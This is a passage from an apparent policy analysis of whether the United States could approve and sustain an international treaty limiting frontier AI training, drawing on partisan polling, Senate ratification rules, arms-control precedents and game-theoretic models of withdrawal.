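Party divisions over AI may be a reaction to President Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025 and favoured rapid AI development. The Washington Times (2026) reports from an Axios Harris poll that the parties' supporters had roughly the same view of AI companies in 2024, but that two years later Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. It links the change to the new administration's policies. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had also become less confident than Republicans in the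 government's ability to regulate AI. That looks more like a judgement about who runs the government than about AI, and it could reverse under a Democratic president.

Democrats may also have changed their minds about the technology itself. They care more about environmental harm, and data centres use a lot of electricity. The reason for the shift matters for an agreement because Democrats' support for strict rules may weaken when Trump leaves office if they are mostly reacting to him, but should last longer if they are reacting to AI.

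Politicians may have divided over AI before the public did. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) analyses surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023, when liberals and conservatives among the public were about equally worried about AI ending humanity. Republican officials were already less supportive than Democrats of government regulation of AI in general, and of several specific measures, such as rules to ensure that AI systems are safe and fair. This may reflect a general Republican dislike of regulation, since people can share a worry without agreeing that the government should deal with it. Local officials also have no role in approving international agreements, and members of Congress may hold different views.

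### Support for international agreements

Few polls ask about an international agreement on AI, and a question about regulation does not show whether people would accept foreign inspectors. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closer with an experiment involving 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, which let them estimate how much each feature changed people's choices.

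Putting safety first raised the chance that people chose a proposal by 12 percentage points. Making a proposal international had only about a quarter of that effect, though it mattered more for military AI. People in Germany, Britain, Brazil, India and South Africa preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans showed no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in the two leading AI powers may be reluctant to support international rules because of their countries' competitive positions.

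Whether people placed themselves on the left or the right did not affect which kind of rules they preferred. That is encouraging for cross-party agreement, but the comparison combined all seven countries and used ideology instead of party, so it could hide differences between Democrats and Republicans.

In *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation reports a survey of 1,202 adults who read a briefing and arguments on both sides before answering. One proposal was for the United States to work towards a treaty, enforced by an international agency, that would ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire without human control. Majorities found the arguments against the proposal convincing, including that it could give an advantage to enemies who used such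 weapons. Even so, 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats supported it.

Overall support was 74 percent, down from 81 percent in 2024. Respondents came from panels that people sign up for, a method Roser avoids, but such a small difference between the parties is still notable. A ban on one type of weapon costs the wider economy much less than a cap on training frontier models, so people who support the ban may not support the cap.

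### What happens when pollsters mention China

Mentioning China can make Americans more supportive of developing AI quickly. In a survey by America's New Majority Project, the share who preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose 14 points after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, to 33 percent, still a minority. Everyone answered the question twice and there was no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers because they guessed the survey's purpose.

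The same survey found that 82 percent of Republicans and 66 percent of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. Verification would make this distrust less of an obstacle, so a survey question that doesn't mention verification probably understates support for such an agreement.

Other polls asked voters more directly to choose between safety and competition. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters in an April survey preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) describes a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of creative organisations, which campaigns for responsible use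 of AI and so had an interest in the answer. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an older survey experiment, concluded that warning people about a US-China arms race requires explaining the trade-offs between policies.

None of this shows how voters would react once a particular president signed an agreement. The imaginary proposals in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment came from neither party, but a real agreement would be linked to the president who signed it. Suppose 75 percent of Republicans support an AI treaty when they know only its terms, but a third of those supporters turn against it after a Democratic president signs it. Republican support would then fall to 50 percent. An experiment could measure this effect by telling some people, but not others, which party backed the treaty. Until someone runs one, polls about treaties in the abstract are better evidence of what voters might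 accept in general than of what they would accept from the other party.

### Worried voters who vote on other issues

Voters can worry about AI and still choose candidates for other reasons. In the poll Jain reports, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among voters who thought human extinction from AI was likely, more than nine in ten did not name it, and these voters made up a quarter of all voters.

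Some of them may think the danger is far away, or that no politician can do much about it. Others may see little difference between the parties. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on the issue. Fox News (2026) found a similarly close result among 1,001 registered voters in April, with 51 percent choosing Democrats and 46 percent Republicans. An earlier Fox News poll found that 63 percent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

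Voters' low interest in AI can make agreement between the parties easier. A senator who works with the other party on AI is unlikely to lose many votes over it, whereas one who compromises on a more familiar dispute might face a challenger at the next primary. But a senator also loses few votes by ignoring AI, and companies and campaign groups have more influence because most voters are not paying attention.

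AI may become a bigger election issue because of its local effects. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres featured prominently in major races before the November 2026 elections. A member of Congress could respond to voters who object to a nearby data centre without taking a position on a global limit on AI, so attention to AI does not necessarily lead to support for international coordination.

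### Divisions within the parties

Republicans disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws, which is called preemption. In May 2025, the Republican-led House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Fewer senators opposed the ban than voted to remove it, because some supporters, including the Republican Ted Cruz, voted for removal once it was clear they would lose. Still, Republicans controlled both chambers and could not agree on a policy that many of their leaders wanted.

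In December 2025 Trump tried an executive order instead, telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could put pressure on states, but only Congress or the courts could override their laws. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, opposed stripping states of their power to regulate AI. Conservatives who want fewer rules for business disagreed with those who want states to make their own decisions or to protect children from harmful AI products. A president who negotiated an international limit on AI could meet similar divisions, though many Republicans who defend state laws might object just as strongly to international ones.

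Trump and many Republican voters also disagree about the pace of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump opposed slowing AI down because he feared China would gain an advantage, while 54 percent of Republicans in a poll they describe thought development was too fast. In the same poll, 67 percent of all adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

The industry is also divided. Leaders of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. The dispute is therefore harder to describe as business against government, since some companies have asked for more restraint than the president wanted. Their motives may be mixed. Rules that apply to everyone would protect a cautious company from less cautious rivals, but expensive rules could also keep smaller competitors out.

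Companies and investors have funded both positions. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that favours light national regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026. Both groups were willing to back candidates from either party, so their spending may deepen disagreements within each party more than disagreements between the parties.

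### Is foreign policy still bipartisan?

How far AI can stay out of party conflict also depends on whether the parties can still agree on foreign policy in general. After the Second World War, moderates in both parties supported combining American military power with international cooperation. The political scientists Charles Kupchan and Peter Trubowitz argued in 2007 that this consensus had collapsed as moderates disappeared from Congress and the Soviet threat, which had encouraged the parties to work together, ended.

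Friedman (2024) finds that most members of both parties still share core internationalist principles. But people who agree that the United States should work with other countries may still reject a particular agreement because of its cost, its terms or the president who negotiated it. The Maryland survey shows that Democrats and Republicans can agree on an AI weapons treaty, but it is weak evidence of how their senators would vote.

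If Kupchan and Trubowitz are right that the Soviet threat helped bring the parties together, rivalry with China might do so again. That would not necessarily make a limit on frontier AI easier to pass. Parties that agree on beating China may find it easier to fund chips and data centres than to approve an international agreement that restrains both countries. Consensus between the parties therefore makes a government more dependable only if what they want is compatible with that agreement.

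### A comparison with Europe

Europeans seem more favourable to coordination than Americans. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in Germany and Britain put safety first about as strongly as Americans did, but unlike Americans they also preferred international rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements depended heavily on whether people thought the EU's existing rules were appropriate, and less directly on their ideology.

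Views on AI still differ by party in Europe. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compared German and American views on moderation, or limits on what AI systems produce. In Germany, supporters of the Greens were more likely than other respondents to back all four kinds of moderation in the survey, as were supporters of the Democrats in the United States. This may be because voters follow their party's leaders, or because people who already hold these views choose those parties.

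The same party division over AI can affect policy differently in different political systems. German parties usually govern in coalitions, so a new government often includes a party from the previous one or has to bargain with partners who want to keep that government's policies. In the United States, the presidency passes entirely from one party to the other. The continuity that coalitions provide has limits, since European governments postponed their rules for high-risk AI even though the ruling parties had not changed and the public had not turned against regulation.

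## Winning approval at home for an international agreement

Public opinion affects an international agreement mainly through the people who have to approve it. An agreement that counts as a treaty under US law can need the votes of as many as 67 senators, so a president can negotiate one that most voters and most senators support and still fail to get it approved. Political dysfunction causes some of these failures, but senators also reject agreements because they dislike the terms, and presidents sometimes set a treaty aside because they would rather use the Senate's time for something else.

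### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader sits at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with legislators, agencies and interest groups from home. A concession that makes sense at one table may be disastrous at the other, but the leader must bring the same deal to both. Approval, in Putnam's sense, covers any decision needed to endorse the deal or carry it out, whether or not anyone votes. For example, if a government promises the International Monetary Fund an austerity programme and the trade unions refuse to cooperate, the deal has failed to win approval at home.

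A country's win-set is the set of international deals it could get approved at home. Two countries can agree only on a deal that is in both their win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements that one country or the other then rejected for domestic reasons. Putnam concludes that their win-sets did not overlap.

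Domestic politics can also help an agreement. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Within each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it adopted on its own. The summit gave these minorities the extra influence they needed, and the governments carried out almost everything they had promised. An official who wants compulsory safety tests for AI models might use an international agreement in the same way. But Putnam expects foreign persuasion to work best between countries with close relations, and better on economic questions than on military ones, so it may do little between the United States and China.

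A government may break a promise to other governments because it gains by cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or because it fails to win approval at home for one it meant to keep. Putnam calls the second case involuntary defection. Other governments may find it hard to tell the two apart, because a leader who has decided to break a promise can blame the legislature.

### When a deal can pass

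Suppose every possible AI agreement falls on a scale of strictness from 0 (the status quo) to 10 (a complete halt to frontier training). Each senator has an ideal point on the scale and prefers whichever option is closer to it. A senator whose ideal is 2 prefers a deal at 3 to the status quo, finds a deal at 4 exactly as good as the status quo, and votes against anything stricter. In general, a senator with ideal point *i* accepts any deal up to 2*i*. The other country accepts only deals of 3 or more, because a weaker limit would not justify the trouble of inspections.

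If the 100 senators are lined up from the one who wants the strictest agreement to the one who wants the loosest, the 67th senator's vote completes the two-thirds majority. If that senator's ideal is 2, the Senate will accept anything up to 4, and deals from 3 to 4 can pass in both countries. If polarisation then moves the 67th senator's ideal to 1, the Senate will accept nothing above 2, so no deal is possible.

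| Situation | Ideal of the deciding senator | Strictest deal the Senate accepts | Deals both countries accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds rule, before polarisation | 2 | 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Two-thirds rule, after polarisation | 1 | 2 | None |
| Simple majority, before or after | 3 | 6 | 3 to 6 |

The median senator's ideal is 3 both before and after polarisation. After polarisation, most senators still prefer a deal at 3 to the status quo, and the other country would sign it, but the Senate cannot approve it. This gridlock comes from the distance between senators combined with the two-thirds rule. If a simple majority were enough, the same senators could approve any deal from 3 to 6.

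Whether senators approve a deal depends as much on the status quo as on the deal itself, because they compare the two. Putnam points out that win-sets shrink when people think they can live comfortably without an agreement, which is more common in large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States. A crisis could make more deals acceptable. If an AI disaster made having no agreement seem one point worse to every senator, the senator with an ideal of 1 would accept deals up to 3, and one deal could pass even after polarisation.

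Disagreement at home can enlarge a win-set, the set of agreements that could win approval there. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 percent of the people who decide want only deal A, another 45 percent want only deal B, and the remaining 10 percent would take either. Each deal then has 55 percent support against no deal, so the negotiator has two possible agreements to offer abroad. If 90 percent wanted only deal A, deal B could not pass. This advantage depends on majority rule, however. With a two-thirds requirement, neither deal could pass in the divided country.

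### How many people can say no

The 67th senator in the example is a veto player, because no deal can pass without that vote or another to replace it. Real agreements often have several veto players. If a limit on AI also needs a law to carry it out, the House of Representatives must agree too, and it may find a deal that satisfies the Senate too strict. Adding a veto player can shrink the win-set but never enlarge it, and whether it shrinks depends on what the new player wants. For example, a second chamber with the same views as the first adds time and paperwork but rules out no deals.

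Some people can delay a treaty without a formal right to block it. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and 26 co-sponsors introduced a resolution in 1995 urging President Clinton not to submit the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. They were too few to defeat a treaty on the floor if every senator voted, but they could make submitting it politically difficult. A small group can also delay a treaty by threatening a long debate, because Senate leaders want the time for other business.

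### Can a difficult Senate help a negotiator?

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that a negotiator can gain power by being visibly unable to make concessions. In the example before polarisation, suppose the president wants a deal near 3 and the other country wants one near 6. If a simple majority could approve the deal, the other country could hold out for 6. With the two-thirds rule, the president can truthfully reply that the Senate will accept nothing above 4. American negotiators used this argument in the 1970s, warning Panama several times that a new canal treaty would need the support of at least 67 senators.

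The tactic fails if the win-set becomes too small. Once the 67th senator's ideal falls to 1, the president can credibly cite the Senate's opposition but cannot get a deal. Kelley and Pevehouse, in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015), add that the advantage may shrink if the United States repeatedly negotiates treaties that it does not ratify, because other governments then have less reason to make concessions for the sake of its membership. A former State Department legal adviser whom they cite said that negotiating partners had no confidence that the executive could get a controversial treaty through the Senate.

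Uncertainty makes the problem worse. Putnam notes that governments tend to misjudge one another's domestic politics, even among allies. Chinese officials deciding whether to restrain their own companies would have to predict senators' votes, which even American presidents often get wrong. If they doubted that the Senate would approve the agreement, they might demand more in return or wait for the vote before acting.

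### When the Senate supports arms control

Arms control is the closest precedent for a mutual limit on frontier AI, since it also requires rival powers to give up something useful and check on each other. Between 1963 and 2021, the United States made 24 major decisions on joining, extending or leaving arms control treaties. It supported the treaty in 15 cases and refused to sign, failed to ratify or withdrew in the other nine.

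Across these cases, two combinations of conditions went with refusal or withdrawal. One was a Democratic president and a treaty that lacked reciprocity because it gave a rival better terms, left out a major power, or bound a country that both American parties believed was cheating. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999, fits this description because opponents objected that rivals could keep testing while the United States could not. The other was a Republican president and a strong group of conservatives in the Senate, as when Trump left two arms control treaties in his first term.

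Support also followed two patterns. Democratic presidents succeeded with reciprocal treaties, and Republican presidents supported treaties during the Cold War, when the conservative group in the Senate was weaker. The four patterns account for 21 of the 24 decisions. They cannot explain why George W. Bush abandoned one treaty with Russia in 2001 and signed another in 2002, although every recorded condition was the same. With so few cases, a pattern may also rest on two or three events that had other causes.

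The need for reciprocity complicates Amodei's plan, in which democracies agree on limits before they approach authoritarian governments. A treaty that restrained American companies but not Chinese ones would lack reciprocity, and under a Democratic president it would resemble the test ban in both respects. Starting with voluntary company limits, as Amodei suggests, would avoid a Senate vote at that stage.

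Despite polarisation, the 33 Senate votes on security treaties between 1948 and 2020 show no clear trend towards more opposition. Democratic presidents did face a larger share of votes against than Republican ones. These votes probably make approval look easier than it is, because a president who expects to lose can keep a treaty away from the Senate, and Senate leaders can decline to schedule a vote. If more of the hardest treaties were held back in this way, opposition in the remaining votes could stay the same even as fewer treaties were approved.

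### Treaties that wait

A treaty can fail even when enough senators support it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea reached the Senate in 1994. Presidents of both parties listed it as a priority, and at times more than two-thirds of senators supported it, but the Senate never approved it. Kelley and Pevehouse explain such cases by opportunity cost, meaning what else the president and the Senate could have done with the same time and effort. Voters rarely reward a treaty, so a health bill or a tax cut usually looks like a better use of that time.

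Kelley and Pevehouse tracked 352 treaties among several countries that the United States had signed, from 1967 onwards. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years, and the Senate took another two years on average to approve those it dealt with. The United States eventually ratified about three-quarters of the 352. That record is better than the Senate's reputation suggests, but weak compared with those of other rich democracies. *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*, an earlier draft of their article, cites a count of 76 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 and open to all countries. The United States had ratified 34 of them, the second-lowest total in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

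Kelley and Pevehouse found that presidents wait longer to send treaties to the Senate when their party is stronger in Congress, which suggests that a lack of votes is not the main obstacle. A typical increase in the president's share of seats lengthened the expected wait by nearly a quarter, and popular presidents were slower too. Strong presidents seem to use their strength for domestic laws. The Senate also approved more treaties in presidential election years, an average of about 8.5, compared with 4.2 in years without a national election. By then controversial domestic bills have stalled, which leaves time for other business.

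Treaties that needed a new law to take effect took about 40 percent longer to win the Senate's approval, and the delay grew when the president's party held more seats. A treaty capping AI training would almost certainly need such a law, so the Senate could be slow to approve it even under a president whose party controlled Congress, especially if that president had an ambitious domestic programme.

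These results may not hold for every AI agreement. Kelley and Pevehouse left out treaties between just two countries, so their evidence doesn't cover a pact between Washington and Beijing alone. Many of the treaties they studied were also technical and obscure, and a president who believed that frontier AI threatened the country would not neglect an agreement about it. Opportunity cost is probably a bigger threat to useful but dull measures, such as a treaty on common testing standards, than to a limit that a president has made a priority.

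Some people oppose a treaty because of its terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *On International Treaties, the United States Refuses to Play Ball* lists ten treaties that the United States has not ratified and the arguments against each, many of which concern sovereignty. Opponents of the treaty on discrimination against women objected to UN monitoring, and opponents of the International Criminal Court feared politically motivated prosecutions of American soldiers. The United States did not even sign the treaty banning landmines, because the Defense Department wanted to keep them in Korea. Senators may be mistaken to reject foreign inspectors in American data centres for similar reasons, but just as many might do so in a less polarised Senate.

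### Why hawks win approval more easily than doves

An agreement's chances of approval also depend on which president signs it. Richard Nixon could visit communist China in 1972 because few Americans suspected him of being soft on communism. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains why hawks, who put more weight on military strength, should have this advantage and what doves can do about it.

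According to one argument, a president has good information about whether a rival will keep an arms treaty, while most senators have much less. A hawk would not want to cut weapons if the rival were likely to cheat, so senators can infer from a hawk's signature that the deal is probably safe. A dove might want to cut weapons anyway, to spend the money on something else. Senators therefore learn little from a dove's signature and may reject a good deal because they cannot tell it from a bad one.

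A respected defence specialist in the Senate can solve this problem by endorsing the deal. But specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues and often want something in return. In the example before polarisation, the 67th senator accepts deals up to 4 but is unsure that the other country will comply. If the specialist's ideal is 1, a deal at 3 is two points from that ideal and the status quo is only one point away, so the specialist will ask for a concession worth at least one point. For a deal at 4, the concession must be worth at least two points.

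Other senators can still trust a specialist's endorsement when they know the president made concessions to get it. The specialist knows whether the deal is safe and would demand far more to support a dangerous one, so modest concessions are a sign that the deal is safe. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium. The premium usually takes the form of more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover.

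Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, easily won approval for nuclear agreements with Moscow. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, nearly won support for the SALT II treaty by raising defence spending, but a series of crises made the Soviet Union look more dangerous, and the concessions needed for approval became too great. Barack Obama, also a Democrat, won approval for the New START treaty in 2010 by agreeing to modernise the nuclear arsenal. The Senate passed it by 71 votes to 26, with support from only 32 percent of the Republicans who voted. Across all the major treaties with Moscow, Republican presidents won larger majorities, but Democrats got their treaties ratified at about the same rate.

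In Kreps and colleagues' model, polarisation raises the premium because it moves a Democratic president's views further from those of the senators who decide. More of the possible agreements then require too large a premium, and the rest contain smaller arms cuts. The premium also rises if senators want to deny the other party a victory. An outside observer can hardly tell this motive from sincere hawkishness, because both produce the same votes, so it is difficult to say how much of the Senate's resistance to arms control is dysfunction.

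If the argument carries over to AI, a president known for being tough on China and friendly to AI companies would find it easier to win approval for a limit than one who had campaigned for a pause, but may be less interested in having one. The usual promise of more spending to win support at home could also cause trouble. Moscow did not object when American presidents promised more defence spending during the debates over SALT II and New START. For an AI agreement, the obvious equivalent is more money for military AI or for data centres that the cap does not cover. China might see this as a way around the cap, since the same chips and many of the same methods could be used for work that the cap does cover.

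### Going around the Senate

Presidents who cannot get 67 Senate votes, or do not want to try, can make international agreements in other ways. Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* cites a 2015 paper by the political scientist Jeffrey Peake, who found that modern presidents make 95 percent of their binding international agreements as executive agreements. When Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the Iran nuclear deal was not a treaty, he said "you can't pass a treaty anymore". That was an exaggeration, as the Senate had approved New START less than five years earlier.

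Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, show that presidents have been making fewer binding agreements of both kinds.

| President | Treaties sent to the Senate per year | Executive agreements per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | About 23 | 257 |
| George W. Bush | About 12 | 230 |
| Barack Obama | About 5 | 148 |

Non-binding agreements have replaced binding ones for many purposes. No government department kept a central record of them, so Bradley and colleagues built one from public documents and freedom of information requests to more than twenty federal agencies. They found more than 3,000 agreements from about three decades, including joint statements by leaders and more formal memoranda between agencies, and the true total is probably higher. They also conclude that most of the important agreements of the last three administrations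 before their study were non-binding.

These agreements avoid a vote, and the executive branch says they can cover almost any subject. Until September 2023 it did not have to report them to Congress or publish them, but a law passed in December 2022 now requires this for some of them. Bradley and colleagues think a gridlocked Congress helped make such agreements attractive, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the experts and officials they asked in more than a dozen other countries described a similar shift without having the US Senate's two-thirds rule. Speed, secrecy and flexibility also appeal to governments with cooperative legislatures.

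Negotiators still have reasons to want a binding agreement. In *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a set of slides for the Council of Europe, Hathaway says that breaking one may damage a country's reputation and invite penalties from its partners, and that domestic courts may help enforce it. Partners may disagree about whether an agreement is binding. The United States regarded the 2015 Iran deal as non-binding, while Iran insisted it was binding.

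Avoiding the Senate can itself cause a dispute. In 2022 Republican senators demanded that any renewed Iran deal come to them as a treaty. David Koplow, a professor of national security law, told Roll Call that their real aim was to kill the deal.

### Which route an AI commitment could take

A president can use a non-binding agreement to promise what the executive branch already has the power to do. Most commentators think that binding agreements a president makes alone must relate to independent presidential powers, such as recognising foreign governments or settling claims. Neither kind of agreement lets a president create new legal duties for private companies. Kreps and colleagues point out that even agreements that skip formal ratification may need legislative majorities to carry them out. These general rules suggest the following division for AI, though the details would depend on how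 far existing laws reach.

| Commitment | Likely route | Would it need a new US law? |
|---|---|---|
| A hotline and sharing of incident reports that the government already holds | Non-binding agreement | Probably not |
| Limits on how the armed forces use AI | Non-binding agreement, perhaps an executive agreement on the president's own authority, or a treaty | Often not, because the president commands the armed forces |
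| Shared methods for testing models that companies submit voluntarily | Non-binding agreement between testing institutes | No, but the institutes need funding from Congress |
| Compulsory tests or incident reports from companies | Non-binding agreement on common standards, or an executive agreement with congressional authority | Yes, unless an existing law already allows them |
| A cap on training runs, with inspections | Treaty, or an executive agreement with congressional authority | Almost certainly |

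Arguments about the Senate give too little attention to the route with congressional authority, which replaces the two-thirds vote with ordinary majority votes in both houses. In the worked example, it could save deals between 3 and 6 if the House agreed. Congress used this route in 1972 to approve the Interim Agreement limiting nuclear missiles, part of SALT I, by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House. The Senate majority was large enough to approve it as a treaty, so the case does not show that the route can save a divisive agreement.

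In practice, a bare majority of senators may not be enough, because opponents can usually prolong debate on a bill until 60 senators vote to end it. If the 60th senator in the polarised example had an ideal of 1.5, only a deal at exactly 3 could pass.

Congress can change its procedure. After it failed to approve a change to customs rules that American negotiators had promised in the 1960s, it passed a trade law in 1974 that guaranteed future trade deals a yes-or-no vote. The law also created committees of business representatives to advise the negotiators, so that the businesses most affected would see what other countries would accept. A similar law for AI could reassure foreign governments before talks began. But Congress would have to pass it first, and members who oppose limits on AI would have good reason to vote against it.

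For the most demanding commitments, a non-binding agreement only postpones the need for domestic approval. An American president and China's leader could announce a cap on AI training without asking Congress. But without a law, the cap would depend on American companies choosing to respect it, and without money from Congress, nobody would carry out inspections. In Putnam's terms, the president would still have to negotiate at the domestic table, but after making the promise.

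### Approval in the European Union and China

Approval in the European Union involves more layers than in the United States, but most of them have lower thresholds. When the EU makes an agreement in its own name, the European Commission usually negotiates it, and the member governments in the Council of the EU decide whether to conclude it. On most subjects, this requires the support of 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. The European Parliament must also consent if the agreement covers matters on which it makes law jointly with the Council, as it did for the AI Act. An agreement on testing standards might therefore pass without the support of every government.

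A limit on frontier AI could be harder to approve, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. An agreement that covered both EU and national powers would probably need ratification in all 27 countries. Suppose 26 governments prefer a level of 3 or more on the scale of strictness and one prefers 1. The usual voting rule would allow a deal at 3, but unanimity would not. Each government may also have to satisfy coalition partners and a national parliament. Putnam uses European farm policy to show how such layers make a refusal more likely.

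In China, the standing committee of the national legislature ratifies treaties and important agreements. The Communist Party controls the legislature, which is therefore very unlikely to reject an agreement that the party's top leaders have accepted. Other institutions may still influence an agreement before it reaches the legislature. Putnam recalls that the Japanese military, which did not answer to voters, had a special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. China's armed forces, security agencies and large technology companies could similarly resist an agreement that let foreigners inspect their computers, but outsiders would see little of the argument.

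An easy formal vote can also weaken a country's bargaining position. Diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot plausibly say that their legislature will refuse a deal, whereas American diplomats can point to 34 hostile senators. For the same reason, China's partners can be more confident that it is able to keep its leaders' promises, at least while those leaders want to keep them. But easy approval does not make an agreement more attractive to Beijing. In the worked example, a legislature that always votes yes does not lower the other country's minimum of 3. If China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, as Salib argues, the win-sets may not overlap, however easily its leaders can get a treaty approved.

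## Keeping an agreement when the government changes

A limit on frontier AI would have to last for years after a country approved it. In that time, people who opposed the agreement from the start could come to power. The United States has left some agreements soon after the presidency changed hands, while others have survived four or five changes of president. Even the prospect of a change in leadership can weaken an agreement, because a country that expects its partner to leave has less reason to keep its own promises.

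### How the next election affects behaviour today

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both countries race. If they face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to end cooperation for good if the other cheats. Let *T* be a country's payoff from cheating while the other shows restraint, *R* its payoff when both show restraint, and *P* its payoff when both race. Let δ be the weight a country puts on the next round relative to this one.

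A country that keeps the agreement gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. A country that cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs used earlier (5, 3 and 1), the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A country with a δ of 0.6 is above it. It would gain 2 now by cheating but lose 2 in every later round, and those losses add up to 3 in today's terms.

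Now suppose that after each round there is a chance *q* that a new government, in either country, openly leaves and cooperation ends. Future cooperation is then worth less, because it may never happen, and the condition becomes

δ(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *q* is 0.25, the left side falls from 0.6 to 0.45, which is below 0.5. The later losses from cheating then count as about 1.6, less than the immediate gain of 2, so both countries cheat before either government changes. If a round is one presidential term, a *q* of 0.25 could mean an even chance that the other party wins and an even chance that its president then leaves the agreement. The agreement holds only if *q* is at most about 0.17 when δ is 0.6, or about 0.44 when δ is 0.9.

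The risk that the United States will leave an agreement weakens China's reason to comply as much as it weakens America's. Even a Chinese leader who expects to stay in power for decades would lose the rewards of cooperation if the next US president withdrew, and so might cheat first.

This calculation assumes that both countries see cheating immediately, that *q* never changes, and that no later government returns to the agreement. It also assumes that a new government withdraws openly, so its partner is not left showing restraint alone. Secret cheating by a new government would make the condition harder to meet. But *q* might fall over time if the agreement worked well and companies got used to it.

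The payoffs also stay the same in every round, which may be unrealistic for AI. McGillivray and Smith point out in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* that a temporary jump in the gain from cheating makes cooperation much harder to sustain. If a technical breakthrough raised that gain from 5 to 9 for one round, a country would need a δ of at least 0.75 to resist cheating, even with no risk of turnover.

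Turnover also matters more the longer an agreement has to last. If elections come every four years and each carries a 25 percent chance of exit, an agreement has a 56 percent chance of lasting eight years but only a 24 percent chance of lasting twenty. A cap on AI training meant to give safety researchers eight years is therefore more likely to last as long as needed than one that has to hold for two decades.

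### What happened to earlier American agreements

| Agreement | Form in US law | When the US took part | How participation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, limiting missile defences | Treaty | 1972–2002 | George W. Bush withdrew |
| INF Treaty, banning medium-range land-based missiles | Treaty | 1988–2019 | Trump withdrew |
| New START, limiting long-range nuclear weapons | Treaty | 2011–2026 | The treaty expired |
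| Iran nuclear deal | Non-binding, in the American view | 2015–2018 | Trump withdrew |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | Executive agreement | 2016–2020 and 2021–2026 | Trump withdrew twice, and Biden rejoined in between |

The Iran deal and the Paris Agreement fit the pessimistic argument best. A Democratic president joined each without a Senate vote, and his Republican successor withdrew. Myrick (2026) recalls in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* that Senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders during the Iran talks, telling them that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal. Some in the White House had expected moderate Republicans to support an agreement, but the approaching 2016 presidential primaries made the issue more partisan. According to Myrick, polarisation this severe removes the bargaining advantage that opposition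 at home can give a negotiator, because opponents may want the talks to fail.

The two older arms control treaties fit this pattern less well. Republican presidents signed both, and later Republican presidents withdrew from them after several presidents from both parties had kept them. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty because it prohibited missile defences he wanted to build. Trump accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, as the Obama administration had before him. A different president might have stayed longer, but a treaty is at risk under any president when the other side cheats.

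New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the US and Russia, survived three changes of US president and expired on schedule, after Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had used the one extension it allowed. The most serious breakdown came in 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. A change of government in Moscow cannot explain the suspension, because Putin himself had agreed to the extension two years earlier.

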